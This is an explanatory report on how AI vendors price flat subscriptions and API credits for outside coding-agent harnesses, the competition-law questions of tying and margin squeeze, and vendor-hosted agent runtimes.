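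According to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, logging in to an outside application with ChatGPT gives it only the subscriber's name, email address and profile picture. The application must still ask separately to use the subscriber's allowance. The subscriber can refuse and log in anyway, or agree and set a limit on how much the application may use. Agreeing doesn't give the application access to the subscriber's ChatGPT conversations or memory.

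Usage in the partner's product counts against the subscriber's existing limits, with no separate allowance. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* prohibits subscribers from sharing their credentials or reselling access. OpenAI's arrangement includes the $20 Plus plan, so it is more generous to people on cheap plans than API credits are, since neither company gives those credits to its $20 individual subscribers.

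Reports of how many partners accept a ChatGPT allowance range from about 15 to more than 60. The lower figure is better supported for the launch. Shipper (2026), who had tested several of the new products before the conference, reported in *Vibe Check* that portable Plus and Pro usage was "starting with about 15 partners". OpenAI's help page names six initial partners (Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel), but only for the login. The larger figure may include later additions or other kinds of partner, such as those in the separate marketplace for business software that OpenAI announced at the same event.

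OpenAI describes the partner group as limited, and developers must fill in a form to ask to join. A harness can use a ChatGPT subscriber's allowance either as an approved partner or through the Codex login, which OpenAI has publicly supported in tools such as OpenCode. The partner route gives subscribers more control, because they can cap each product's usage, but it also lets OpenAI choose which products take part.

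OpenAI is also combining its separate limits for ordinary ChatGPT use and Codex use. Starting in December, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers will have one allowance for both, measured in tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*. Quick replies from its "Instant" chat won't count. OpenAI expects that most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than before, but Keverenge (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that the company hadn't disclosed the size of the new limits. If connected products draw on the shared allowance, a long agent run in one of them could leave a subscriber with less usage in both ChatGPT and Codex.

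### The terms of the API credits

By October 29, OpenAI was offering nearly the same API credits that Anthropic had introduced three weeks earlier. *OpenAI zieht nach* (Cornelißen, 2026), a comparison for a German technology site, shows that the two companies' team plans have identical terms. Each standard seat adds $20 a month to a shared team credit and each premium seat adds $100, up to a total of $500. Five premium seats reach that cap, so a team with 50 gets $10 per person, which does little to pay for an independent harness.

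Subscribers at both companies have to claim the credit, and can do so only after seven days on an eligible plan. The subscriber links the plan to one API account, which receives the credit each month. At Anthropic, everyone with an API key in that account spends from the same balance, and only support staff can change which account is linked. OpenAI requires the same email address for the subscription and the API account. It also limits availability by country and user group, and reserves the right to change or end the offer.

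What the credits exclude matters more for the choice of harness. Anthropic doesn't let subscribers spend them on:

- interactive Claude Code, whether in a terminal, a code editor, the desktop application or a browser
- extra usage beyond a plan's limits
- Claude bought through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry

Subscribers can spend the credits on direct calls to Anthropic's API, on the Agent SDK with an API key, and on Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted runtime. They can't spend them on Claude bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so companies that have set up an independent harness that way would have to connect it directly to Anthropic to use the credits.

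OpenAI's credits cover its main programming interfaces, including those that independent harnesses use to call its models. They don't cover Codex, OpenAI's own harness, when it runs with an API key. A subscriber can therefore spend the credit on an OpenAI model in OpenCode, but not on the same model in Codex. Similarly, Anthropic's subscribers can't use their credit to get more interactive time in Claude Code. Both companies' credits instead go to scripts, new applications and other developers' harnesses.

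Anthropic's October credit is also a better deal for most subscribers than the one it planned in May, even though the $100 and $200 amounts are the same. The May credit would have replaced the included allowance for the Agent SDK and `claude -p`, while the October credit is added to it. The subscriber with $1,200 of `claude -p` usage still pays $100, and also gets $100 of credit to spend at API prices elsewhere. The exception is Pro subscribers, who would have received $20 under the May plan and now get no credit, though they kept their allowance for scripts.

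When the credit runs out, Anthropic stops answering API requests until the next month unless the account has other credits or automatic payments. This can interrupt a long task, but it also gives someone trying out an unattended agent a firm spending limit that works in any harness.

### Google, GitHub Copilot and a Chinese coding plan

In February 2026, Google also restricted the accounts of some subscribers who had used their plans in outside harnesses. It is unclear whether Google has since relaxed its policy, so an API key is the safer choice for its models too.

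On June 1, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, replaced its earlier limits with credits that run down with usage. In May, Zed had said that OpenAI was keeping subscription access for outside tools "even as others move toward usage-based billing". Usage-based billing gives vendors less reason to treat harnesses differently. If a vendor charges close to its API price for every token, a subscriber who uses twice as many tokens pays about twice as much, whichever program sends the requests.

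Some Chinese developers sell flat-rate plans specifically for use in other companies' harnesses. In early 2026, the GLM Coding Plan from Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, worked in a list of supported coding tools that included Claude Code, Cline and OpenCode. A subscriber could therefore use Anthropic's harness with a competitor's model. Z.ai still controlled where the cheap usage was available, because the plan covered only the listed tools and Z.ai charged separately for ordinary API calls.

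### What each vendor allows now

| Vendor | Can subscribers use a flat plan in an outside harness? | What can they use instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for their own use of the Agent SDK or `claude -p`. Probably not in independent harnesses. | An API key. Max and Team plans include credits, but Pro doesn't. |
| OpenAI | Yes, in partner products if the subscriber approves. OpenAI also publicly supports it in OpenCode, OpenClaw and similar harnesses. | An API key. Pro and Business plans include credits, which don't cover Codex. |
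| Google | Google restricted some accounts for this in February. Its current policy is unclear. | An API key |
| GitHub Copilot | Plans have used metered credits since June 1, so the flat-rate discount matters less. | Further metered usage |
| Z.ai | Yes, in supported coding tools, as of early 2026 | An API key, billed separately |

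## Why do vendors reserve cheap usage for their own harness?

Anthropic says it limits its subscription prices to its own software because outside agents use too much computing capacity, some waste it, faults in other developers' programs are hard to trace, and resellers abuse subscription logins. These are real problems, but none fully explains a rule that depends on whose harness sends the request. Critics think the company wants to keep its customers and weaken rival harnesses. Economic theory partly supports that explanation, though this market meets only some of the theory's conditions.

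### Agents that run all day

When Anthropic's subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw in April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." According to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), he added that the company was putting customers of its own products and API first. An agent can send requests all night, while a person using a chat window stops to read and sleep. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the cost of running one OpenClaw agent for a full day at $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices.

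No subscriber could have used that much every day, because the plans have weekly limits. Botfarm's measurements imply that the $200 plan allowed about $1,100 of usage a week, which such an agent would use up in about a day or less. Mark Jaquith made a similar objection in a January post, writing that subscribers' "usage limits are the same regardless of what client you're using" (quoted in PiunikaWeb, 2026).

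But a flat price depends on average use, and most subscribers stay far below the limit. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that Anthropic's $200 plan stopped making money once a subscriber used about 10% of the allowance. Suppose ordinary subscribers use 5% and a share *q* run agents that use all of it. Average use is then 5% + 95% × *q*, which reaches 10% when *q* is about 5%, so the whole plan could stop making money if one subscriber in 19 ran such agents. The 5% for ordinary subscribers is an assumption, but the example illustrates why always-on agents can be a problem even with a cap. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue and can take up more than 40% of the computing power it uses to run models for customers.

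Anthropic was also short of capacity. In April, Fortune (2026) reported a series of outages and tighter usage caps at peak hours. In May, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen "something more like 80x" (quoted in Gergely, *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*).

All of this is a good reason to limit heavy use, but the rule instead limits which harness subscribers can use at the flat rate. Anthropic even shipped a plugin that keeps Claude Code working in a loop until the code passes its tests, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's blog post, while someone who uses OpenCode for an hour a day has to pay API prices. When Anthropic rented a data center with more than 220,000 AI chips from SpaceX in May, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and raised the rate limits on its API. A week later,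 it offered users of outside harnesses only a monthly credit to spend at API prices and didn't restore their flat rate.

### Caching and missing telemetry

Cherny also gave a technical reason, reported in The Financial Engineer's *The April every AI plan broke*. Anthropic designs its own tools to reuse cached text as often as possible, while outside harnesses could make its servers reprocess the whole conversation. At the time, cached input cost a tenth of the ordinary price. Without the cache, Anthropic's sample Claude Code session would have cost more than five times as much.

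OpenClaw could indeed have used the cache more efficiently. Its next release did, with changes that Cherny himself had contributed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). But a problem that a harness developer can fix doesn't justify a permanent rule, and not all independent harnesses have it. In Liu and Han's tests with Opus 5.5, OpenCode cost slightly less than Claude Code.

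Subscribers can also reach their limits sooner if their harness keeps missing the cache, because the plans' meters weight each type of token separately. Anthropic's current rule applies equally to efficient and wasteful harnesses, but the company could instead make cache misses count more toward the limit, or accept only harnesses that cache well.

In January, Shihipar had given a different reason: outside harnesses caused bugs and odd traffic that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, because those harnesses didn't send it telemetry, the usage and error data a program reports to its maker. Users then blamed the model for the harness's faults, VentureBeat reported. Harnesses that disguised their requests as Claude Code's presumably made this worse.

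Yet Anthropic lets people run the same harnesses with an API key, even though it gets no more telemetry that way. Shihipar called the API the supported route and invited harness developers to contact him. The concern has some merit, since subscribers may expect more help from customer support than API developers do. But Anthropic could address it more directly by requiring outside harnesses to identify themselves and report errors.

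### Resold accounts

A plan that supplies a dollar's worth of usage for 10 cents or less is also worth reselling. Ars Technica (2026) cites a *Washington Post* finding that unauthorized sellers offered $100 subscriptions for as little as $12. When many buyers share an account, the vendor can't easily tell who sent a request or ban one abuser without cutting off the others.

OpenAI prohibits reselling subscription usage but lets subscribers use independent harnesses. In August 2026, users complained that their Codex limits were inconsistent. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex and ChatGPT team, said most of those affected had used sub2api, a tool for turning subscriptions into API traffic. He said OpenAI doesn't support sharing that traffic with large numbers of people and that its fraud controls flag such sharing. Subscribers may still use their own ChatGPT login in outside open-source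 programs that support it. IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Pi and OpenCode as examples.

Resale is a security problem as well as a commercial one. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers might get their access from subscriptions, stolen API keys or elsewhere. The finding gives vendors a strong reason to police resale, but little reason to stop paying customers from using their own plans in OpenCode.

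Limiting the login to Claude Code doesn't stop resale either. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July a researcher found a hidden tracker in Claude Code that flagged users' time zones, proxy connections and possible links to Chinese AI companies. Shihipar confirmed that Anthropic had added it in March to combat unauthorized resellers and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Anthropic evidently expected some resold access to run through Claude Code.

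The tracker illustrates one advantage of a vendor harness, which is that it lets the vendor look for abuse on the user's machine. But vendors can find a lot of abuse without the harness. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts that the company linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

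### What critics suspect

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile" and, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code." The programmer George Hotz warned Anthropic that it would "convert people to other model providers" rather than win them back to Claude Code.

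Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness, and said that then "they lock out open source." He said he and the investor Dave Morin tried to change the company's mind in April but got only a week's delay. Steinberger had a stake in the dispute because he had joined OpenAI in February, and The Next Web noted that the April rule came soon after his move. But the January block had already affected his program, then called Clawdbot, so his new job can't have been the original reason for the restrictions.

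Anthropic replied that it had to manage growth to keep serving its customers. Cherny offered the caching improvements as a sign of support for open source, and Steinberger credited him with lessening the impact.

Vendors may also want usage data. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* defends the block partly by arguing that Claude Code gives Anthropic transcripts and records of which suggestions users accept or reject. Anthropic can use these to improve its product. However, its servers receive the conversation from any harness that calls Claude, often including which suggestions the user rejected, so the extra data from Claude Code is probably less valuable than it first appears.

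Control of the customer is a more plausible motive. A programmer who works in OpenCode can choose another company's model from a menu, while one who works in Claude Code will usually stay with Claude.

### When does tying pay?

Economists call it tying when a seller offers one product, or a discount on it, only to customers who also take another. Anthropic sells Claude without Claude Code at API prices, so it ties only the discount.

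Tying can be a way to charge heavy users more. In the early twentieth century, IBM leased tabulating machines and required customers to buy its punch cards. Businesses that used the machines more needed more cards, so a markup on cards made them pay more. Anthropic doesn't need a tie to measure use, because its servers count every token. It might still use the harness to roughly separate heavy users from light ones, since people who install OpenClaw are more likely to run agents all day. But this sorts them badly, because a heavy user of `claude -p` keeps the flat rate and a light user of OpenCode doesn't.

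In the 1950s, economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a company with a monopoly on one product gains nothing by also monopolizing a second product that customers use with it. Suppose one company sells the only model, customers would pay $100 for a model and harness together, and competing developers sell harnesses at their cost of $10. The company can charge $90 for the model alone. If it instead sells the model with its own harness for $100, it spends $10 on the harness and still keeps $90. If a better independent harness, still priced at $10, made the combination worth $120, the company could charge $110 for its model, so it should welcome better harnesses.

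Many independent harnesses are free, so that part of the argument applies here. But Anthropic has no monopoly on models, and the argument doesn't account for the possibility that a customer's choice of harness today affects which model they choose next year.

Michael Whinston showed in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) that the argument can also fail when makers of the second product have substantial fixed costs. Once a seller has committed to a tie, it loses the profit on both products whenever a customer chooses a rival's version of the second, so it has a reason to cut its price. Rivals then sell less and may leave the market because they can't cover their fixed costs.

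Whinston found that the Chicago argument still holds if customers need the monopolist's main product and use the second product only with it. But tying can be profitable if the main product has an inferior substitute or the second product has other uses. The agent market meets these conditions because customers can buy other models and run them in OpenCode.

The rest of Whinston's model fits less well. Anthropic has changed its rules so often that rivals can't assume the tie is permanent. Volunteers can keep an open-source harness going with few users, so losing customers may not eliminate it. Claude Code is also free, so Anthropic would gain little from dominating harnesses unless this helped it sell models.

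In *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002), Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman described how a monopolist can protect its main product by tying a second product to it. In their model, a rival starts by selling the second product and later enters the main market. Tying deprives the rival of the early sales that would make later entry worthwhile. One of their examples was Microsoft, whose Windows business faced a possible threat from Netscape's web browser.

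This theory fits better because Anthropic wouldn't need to make money from the harness. A company with a popular harness could train its own model and offer it to existing users, or steer them to whichever model is cheapest. But not every harness maker plans to build a model. Tying cheap usage to Anthropic's harness also works only if customers care more about Claude than about the harness they already use. Otherwise they may leave, as Hotz predicted.

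### Why did OpenAI do the opposite?

OpenAI faces the same costs. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that OpenAI's $200 plan stopped making money when subscribers used a smaller share of their allowance than on Anthropic's plan. Subscriptions also make up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's. Yet OpenAI opened its Codex plans to the independent harnesses OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode, so high costs alone can't explain Anthropic's rule.

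OpenAI may have had more capacity to spare. Its revenue chief wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough computing power, Fortune reported. A rival's memo is weak evidence, but Amodei's account of 80-fold growth supports the claim. A former employee of several AI companies told Axios that Anthropic emphasized efficiency, while people at OpenAI assumed that Altman could always raise more money for computing.

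The companies' market positions differed too. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that businesses moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, and that competitors have struggled to reduce its lead. Anthropic had harness users to keep, while OpenAI could win customers by offering its models in the tools they already used. Axios reported that in May, as Anthropic announced its separate credit for outside tools, Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex. OpenAI might have less reason to stay open to outside tools if it took the lead.

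Google's case complicates both explanations. In February, it restricted subscribers who used OpenClaw, even though it had large data centers of its own and wasn't the leader in coding agents. Three companies are too few to tell how much capacity or market position mattered.

OpenAI has also shown that a vendor can limit its costs by changing how it counts usage. In November it told subscribers that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests, so they would reach their limits sooner at the same price, according to Gupta's *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (2026). A vendor can apply a change like that to heavy users in every harness, including its own.

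### The reversals of June and October

Anthropic suspended its plan to charge separately for scripts about two hours after announcing that it had taken effect, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. It has continued to cover `claude -p` and the Agent SDK at the flat rate, so it can evidently afford to serve some automated use that way. Its concern about costs may still have been sincere, since it may be accepting losses to keep customers. Megalaa and colleagues write that OpenAI's habit of resetting subscribers' limits early helped force Anthropic to abandon planned cuts more than once.

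The suspended plan would have treated a person typing into Claude Code differently from a script running it, which is close to the distinction that the cost argument supports. Without that plan, a script can run Claude Code overnight on the included allowance, while a person typing into an independent harness pays by the token. In July, the harness Pi still warned users who logged in with a Claude account that Anthropic would bill them this way, and Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) found that it did. This rule favors Anthropic's own software however heavily people use it, which fits the critics' explanation better than the company's.

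The October credits are evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that Anthropic is trying to eliminate independent harnesses. Anthropic now gives some subscribers up to $200 a month that they can spend in a rival's harness but not in an interactive Claude Code session. But the credits are fairly cheap for Anthropic, and they also attract developers to its API. If a dollar of API usage costs Anthropic about 25 cents to supply, as SemiAnalysis's June figures imply, a $100 credit costs it at most about $25.

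## Can independent harness makers compete on price?

Independent harness makers can compete on price for light users and for companies that pay by the token. For heavy users on flat subscriptions, they usually can't match the model vendor's price while buying the same model at API rates, so some have turned to cheaper models, and others have users pay the vendor directly, sometimes through an existing ChatGPT plan.

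### The margin squeeze test

Anthropic both supplies and competes with companies that build coding agents on Claude. It sells these companies model access at API prices, and it sells Claude Code to programmers at a flat price. Competition lawyers use the term "margin squeeze" when a supplier's wholesale price is too high for rivals to match its retail price profitably.

The usual test for a margin squeeze is whether a rival as efficient as the supplier could buy at the wholesale price, match the retail price and still cover its costs. Mondaq's *Margin squeeze landmark judgment on the application of abuse rules* describes the EU version, in which there is a squeeze if the retail price is no higher than the wholesale price plus the supplier's own retail costs. Because the test uses the supplier's costs, an inefficient rival can't win just by showing that it loses money.

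For a subscription that costs *P* a month, there is a squeeze if

*P* ≤ (1 − *d*)*V* + *h*

where *V* is the average subscriber's monthly usage at API list prices, *d* is any discount the rival has negotiated, and *h* is the monthly cost per subscriber of everything except the model, such as developing the harness and answering support requests.

Willison used about $1,200 worth of Claude in 30 days on a $100 plan. A rival that charged him $100 and paid list price for the tokens would have lost $1,100, plus *h*. If *h* were $10, the rival would have needed a 92.5% discount on the tokens to break even.

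Anthropic probably lost money on him too. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Anthropic spends about 25 cents to serve usage priced at $1 on the API, so his month would have cost it about $300. But a flat price only has to cover the cost of the average subscriber, so the test needs a mix of users.

The customer mix below is invented for illustration. Light users consume $20 a month at API prices, and heavy users consume $1,200. The plan costs $100, *h* is $10, and each dollar of usage at API prices costs the vendor 25 cents. The last three columns show the monthly profit or loss per subscriber.

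| Share of heavy users | Average usage | Rival paying list price | Rival with a 30% discount | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $79 | +$11 | +$35 | +$70 |
| 8% | $114 | −$24 | +$10 | +$61 |
| 15% | $197 | −$107 | −$48 | +$41 |
| 40% | $492 | −$402 | −$254 | −$33 |

If 5% of subscribers are heavy users, everyone makes money. At 8%, the rival needs the discount to survive. At 15%, the vendor still earns $41 per subscriber, but a rival with equal harness costs loses money even at the discounted price. At 40%, the vendor loses money too, so a rival's more natural complaint would be that the subscription is priced below cost.

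On these assumptions, the vendor profits and a rival paying list price loses money if average usage is between $90 and $360 a month. Anthropic doesn't publish the average for its subscribers. Its enterprise developers average $150 to $250, within that range, but people who buy their own plans may use Claude Code more or less than that.

The range is wide only because list prices are assumed to be far above the vendor's cost. If each API dollar cost the vendor 90 cents, it would start losing money at an average of $100, and the range would almost disappear. The 25-cent figure is also rough because it comes from an estimate of gross margin, which leaves out the cost of training models, so a list price four times as high isn't necessarily excessive. Discounts are hard to check too, because OpenAI typically uses custom contracts with large partners, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor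 following its acquisition by SpaceX*, and outsiders can't see what those partners pay.

A rival that paid list price for model usage could avoid losing money on it by stopping each $100 subscriber at $90 of usage a month, and many light users wouldn't notice the lower limit. But by Botfarm's measurements, Anthropic's $100 plan allows about $2,250 of usage a month, so heavy users would have a strong reason to choose Claude Code.

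Large companies are different because they already pay API prices for Claude Code. A rival paying list price can match the Enterprise plan if its other costs are below the $20 seat fee.

### The law in the United States and the EU

In the United States, a margin squeeze isn't illegal in itself. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers that leased lines from AT&T complained that AT&T charged them too much and its own retail customers too little. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for AT&T. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that when the wholesale and retail prices are each lawful, "there is no basis for imposing antitrust liability" for the relationship between them (quoted in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rejects Antitrust ‘Price Squeeze’ Claim*).

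The ruling still allowed claims of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost with a good prospect of recovering the losses later. A harness maker suing Anthropic would have to prove predatory pricing or show that Anthropic had a duty to supply it. In the illustration, the subscription is priced below cost only when average usage passes $360.

EU law is more favorable to rivals, but only if the supplier is dominant. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), the Court of Justice upheld a €12.6 million fine on the German phone company, which charged rivals for access to its local lines while selling connections to households itself. The European Commission didn't have to prove that either the price to rivals or the price to households was abusive in itself, according to *Het Hof bevestigt de boete*, a summary of the judgment. The Court reasoned that driving out equally efficient rivals would leave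 consumers with less choice and less chance of lower prices in the long run.

In *TeliaSonera* (2011), a Swedish phone company sold wholesale broadband access that it had no regulatory duty to sell. The EU Court of Justice held that a margin squeeze could still be unlawful, even if rivals could manage without the wholesale product. But Jones Day's *EU Court of Justice Provides Guidance on Abusive Margin Squeezes* (2011) notes that whether the product is indispensable still matters when judging the harm. This would help Anthropic, since harness makers can buy other models. A dominant company can also defend its prices on efficiency grounds, according to the European Commission's *Case C-52/09 TeliaSonera* (2018).

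The court in *TeliaSonera* also suggested that a squeeze can exist when rivals make a profit, if lower profit makes it harder for them to compete. On that view, even the rival earning $11 in the illustration might have a case. *Price Squeezes with Positive Margins* (2014) argues that this theory is economically flawed and that a later judgment overruled it.

A harness maker would probably find dominance the hardest thing to prove. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. European authorities seldom find a company dominant with a share much below 40%, so Anthropic would be a borderline case and OpenAI an unlikely one. The result could change if a court looked only at models for coding agents.

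As of early December 2026, no known complaint or ruling accuses an AI vendor of a margin squeeze. Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, but over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In July, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on AI agents that describes their tiered subscriptions and metered APIs. The authority put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global agent market and called for quick action on data access, interoperability and default placement, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The opinion is advisory and doesn't find that any company broke the law.

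Policy researchers Ramzanali and Rajan propose a new rule that would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similar customers, including the provider's own products. Providers could still sell different tiers at different prices, so a dispute over Claude Code might depend on whether a subscriber and a company reselling Claude count as similar customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) supports such a rule but predicts that current US antitrust law will help little and that new legislation is unlikely.

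### How harness makers have responded

Cursor was once one of Anthropic's most important customers. Willison notes that in August 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot reportedly accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue. Cursor's results fit the pattern in the test. Cursor lost money on consumer subscriptions and made a profit on business plans, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*.

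Cursor moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025, and many faced much higher prices when they renewed. The Next Web's *The AI coding fight just moved from the model to the harness* describes an IT consultancy that had paid about $200,000 a year for 800 licenses. Cursor asked for $1.5 million for the same usage, then accepted $250,000. Per license, the old price was about $21 a month, the first offer $156 and the final price $26. The $156 offer is close to what Anthropic's enterprise customers spend per developer on Claude Code, so the consultancy may have been paying far less than its tokens cost.

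The drug company Sanofi faced a price about five times higher, and its chief digital officer said he got "a better deal with Claude Code." But The Next Web also cites data from the routing company Weave showing that Cursor bills rose less than Claude Code bills over six months.

To depend less on its suppliers, Cursor trained its own Composer models, starting from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In March 2026, a developer discovered that one of them was a version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility* argues that this only replaces Cursor's Anthropic bill with the cost of running its own computers. But using its own models also spares Cursor the supplier's markup, which is what squeezes a rival in the illustration. It doesn't help Cursor with customers who insist on Claude.

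In August 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI reversed this decision on December 2. SpaceX had just renamed the product Grok Build, after xAI's Grok models. Cursor had been the largest independent coding agent, and it is now a vendor harness that also offers other companies' models. SpaceX can supply Grok at cost but still has to buy Claude and GPT from competitors.

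Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and bought Windsurf in 2025, is still independent of the model vendors. *Do it all with Devin* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue grew from $492 million in May 2026 to almost $900 million in September. Cognition (2026) announced that annualized revenue was over $1.4 billion by December and that investors valued the company at $78 billion. The company also says it has made Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient.

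Cognition's success doesn't show that a harness maker can match a $100 subscription. Many of its customers are large organizations, including Citi, which has deployed Devin to 14,000 engineers. These customers would generally pay metered prices for Claude Code too. Cognition's fast revenue growth also doesn't mean that it covers its costs. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* reported in August that the company was spending heavily.

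Open-source projects such as OpenCode can avoid the price squeeze by having users pay for their own tokens instead of reselling the model. Cursor's users could have kept OpenAI's models during the dispute by supplying their own API keys, but IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that a key doesn't replace Cursor's own model selection, billing and routing.

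For companies on metered prices, an open-source harness can be cheaper. The Next Web reports that Sapiom, a startup backed by Anthropic, expects to cut its AI spending by 25% with OpenCode. The consultancy Codestrap says its customers' costs fell by 97% on a platform it built. That platform sends most tasks to small Google and OpenAI models, so cheaper models probably account for most of the saving.

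Harness makers can also avoid the squeeze through OpenAI's partner program, which lets subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in approved products. The product's maker doesn't pay for those tokens and only has to cover *h*. This works only for OpenAI's models and only while OpenAI approves the product, so it doesn't help a harness whose users want Claude. OpenAI also still competes with these makers. At the conference where it extended the program, it launched Dots, always-on agents that Shipper compares to OpenClaw.

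### Should anyone object to low prices?

Cheap subscriptions benefit their users. If regulators required a minimum gap between API and subscription prices, a vendor could comply by raising the subscription price instead of lowering the API price. Heavy users would then pay more, and independent harnesses would be no cheaper than before. Buyers lose from a squeeze only if it weakens rivals enough for the vendor to raise prices later or stop improving its product.

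Competition between vendors makes a squeeze less likely. In April 2026, the wholesale price of the best AI rose with the release of new models. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much through the API as GPT-5.4, and Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, by Willison's calculation. Anthropic's Max plan still started at $100. A squeeze would also raise wholesale prices while retail prices stayed the same, but the new models were better, and by November OpenAI was cutting its API prices.

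Harness makers can also switch suppliers. Brookings noted in March that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all strong at coding, and that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 had similar abilities at a much lower price. It also cited data in which Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares of the AI coding tool market, so Claude Code's subscription discount had not yet driven out its main rivals. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all now sell their own harnesses, and switching would protect other harness makers less if every leading vendor reserved its cheap usage for its own harness.

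A price squeeze also can't bankrupt a free harness that sells no model access. OpenCode can keep operating without earning anything from Claude subscribers, but using it with Claude isn't cheap, because users still pay API prices.

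## What moves to the vendor when tools and hosting are bundled with the model?

Companies that pay by the token get no subscription discount, but vendors can still draw them away from independent harnesses by running more of the agent for them. A vendor can provide individual tools such as web search, store the conversation, or run the whole harness and its sandbox as a hosted runtime. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell hosted runtimes for little more than the price of the tokens, and customers who use them don't have to build and maintain an agent system themselves. The vendor then controls the agent loop, keeps the transcript log, and usually supplies the sandbox.

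### Vendor-run tools and stored conversations

A harness on the user's machine normally carries out each action, so it can check every request first. But when web search is bundled with the model, Anthropic's servers run the search and pass the results to the model, sometimes several times in one turn, before the harness receives an answer. The harness's developer can leave the tool out or limit it to certain sites, but can't check each search before it runs.

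At Anthropic's rates, 20 searches cost 20 cents plus the tokens in the results, which count as input again on later turns. Code execution moves more of the work to Anthropic, because the program runs in its container instead of on the user's computer. Anthropic waives the code execution fee when the tool is combined with web search or fetch. This favors developers who take both from Anthropic, though few will notice because of the monthly free hours.

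Vendors can also store the conversation history. In a hosted session, the customer's program sends only the new message, and the vendor's software keeps the rest and determines what the model sees. Both companies' runtimes automatically compact long sessions, condensing earlier material as the conversation approaches the model's limit. Developers no longer have to write that code, but they have less say over which details are kept.

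### Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API

Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in April 2026. The customer specifies the model, instructions, tools and sandbox settings, then starts a session and sends it a task. Anthropic runs the agent loop on its own servers and streams back the results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service suits tasks that run for minutes or hours, including scheduled jobs.

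OpenAI released a similar service in September. *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes it as the harness behind Codex, now run for developers on OpenAI's servers. It can divide a job among several subagents, each with its own context. One customer quoted in the announcement raised its evaluation score from 0.71 to 0.85 after switching, but OpenAI chose the testimonial, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from the harness.

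| | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the harness | $0.08 per hour of running time, including Anthropic's sandbox | None |
| Other charges | Tokens at API prices, $10 per 1,000 web searches | Tokens at API prices, standard tool rates, container rates for OpenAI's sandbox |
| Sandbox | A new Linux container for each session, or the customer's own | A Linux container with 1 to 4 virtual processors, or one from the customer or a partner company |
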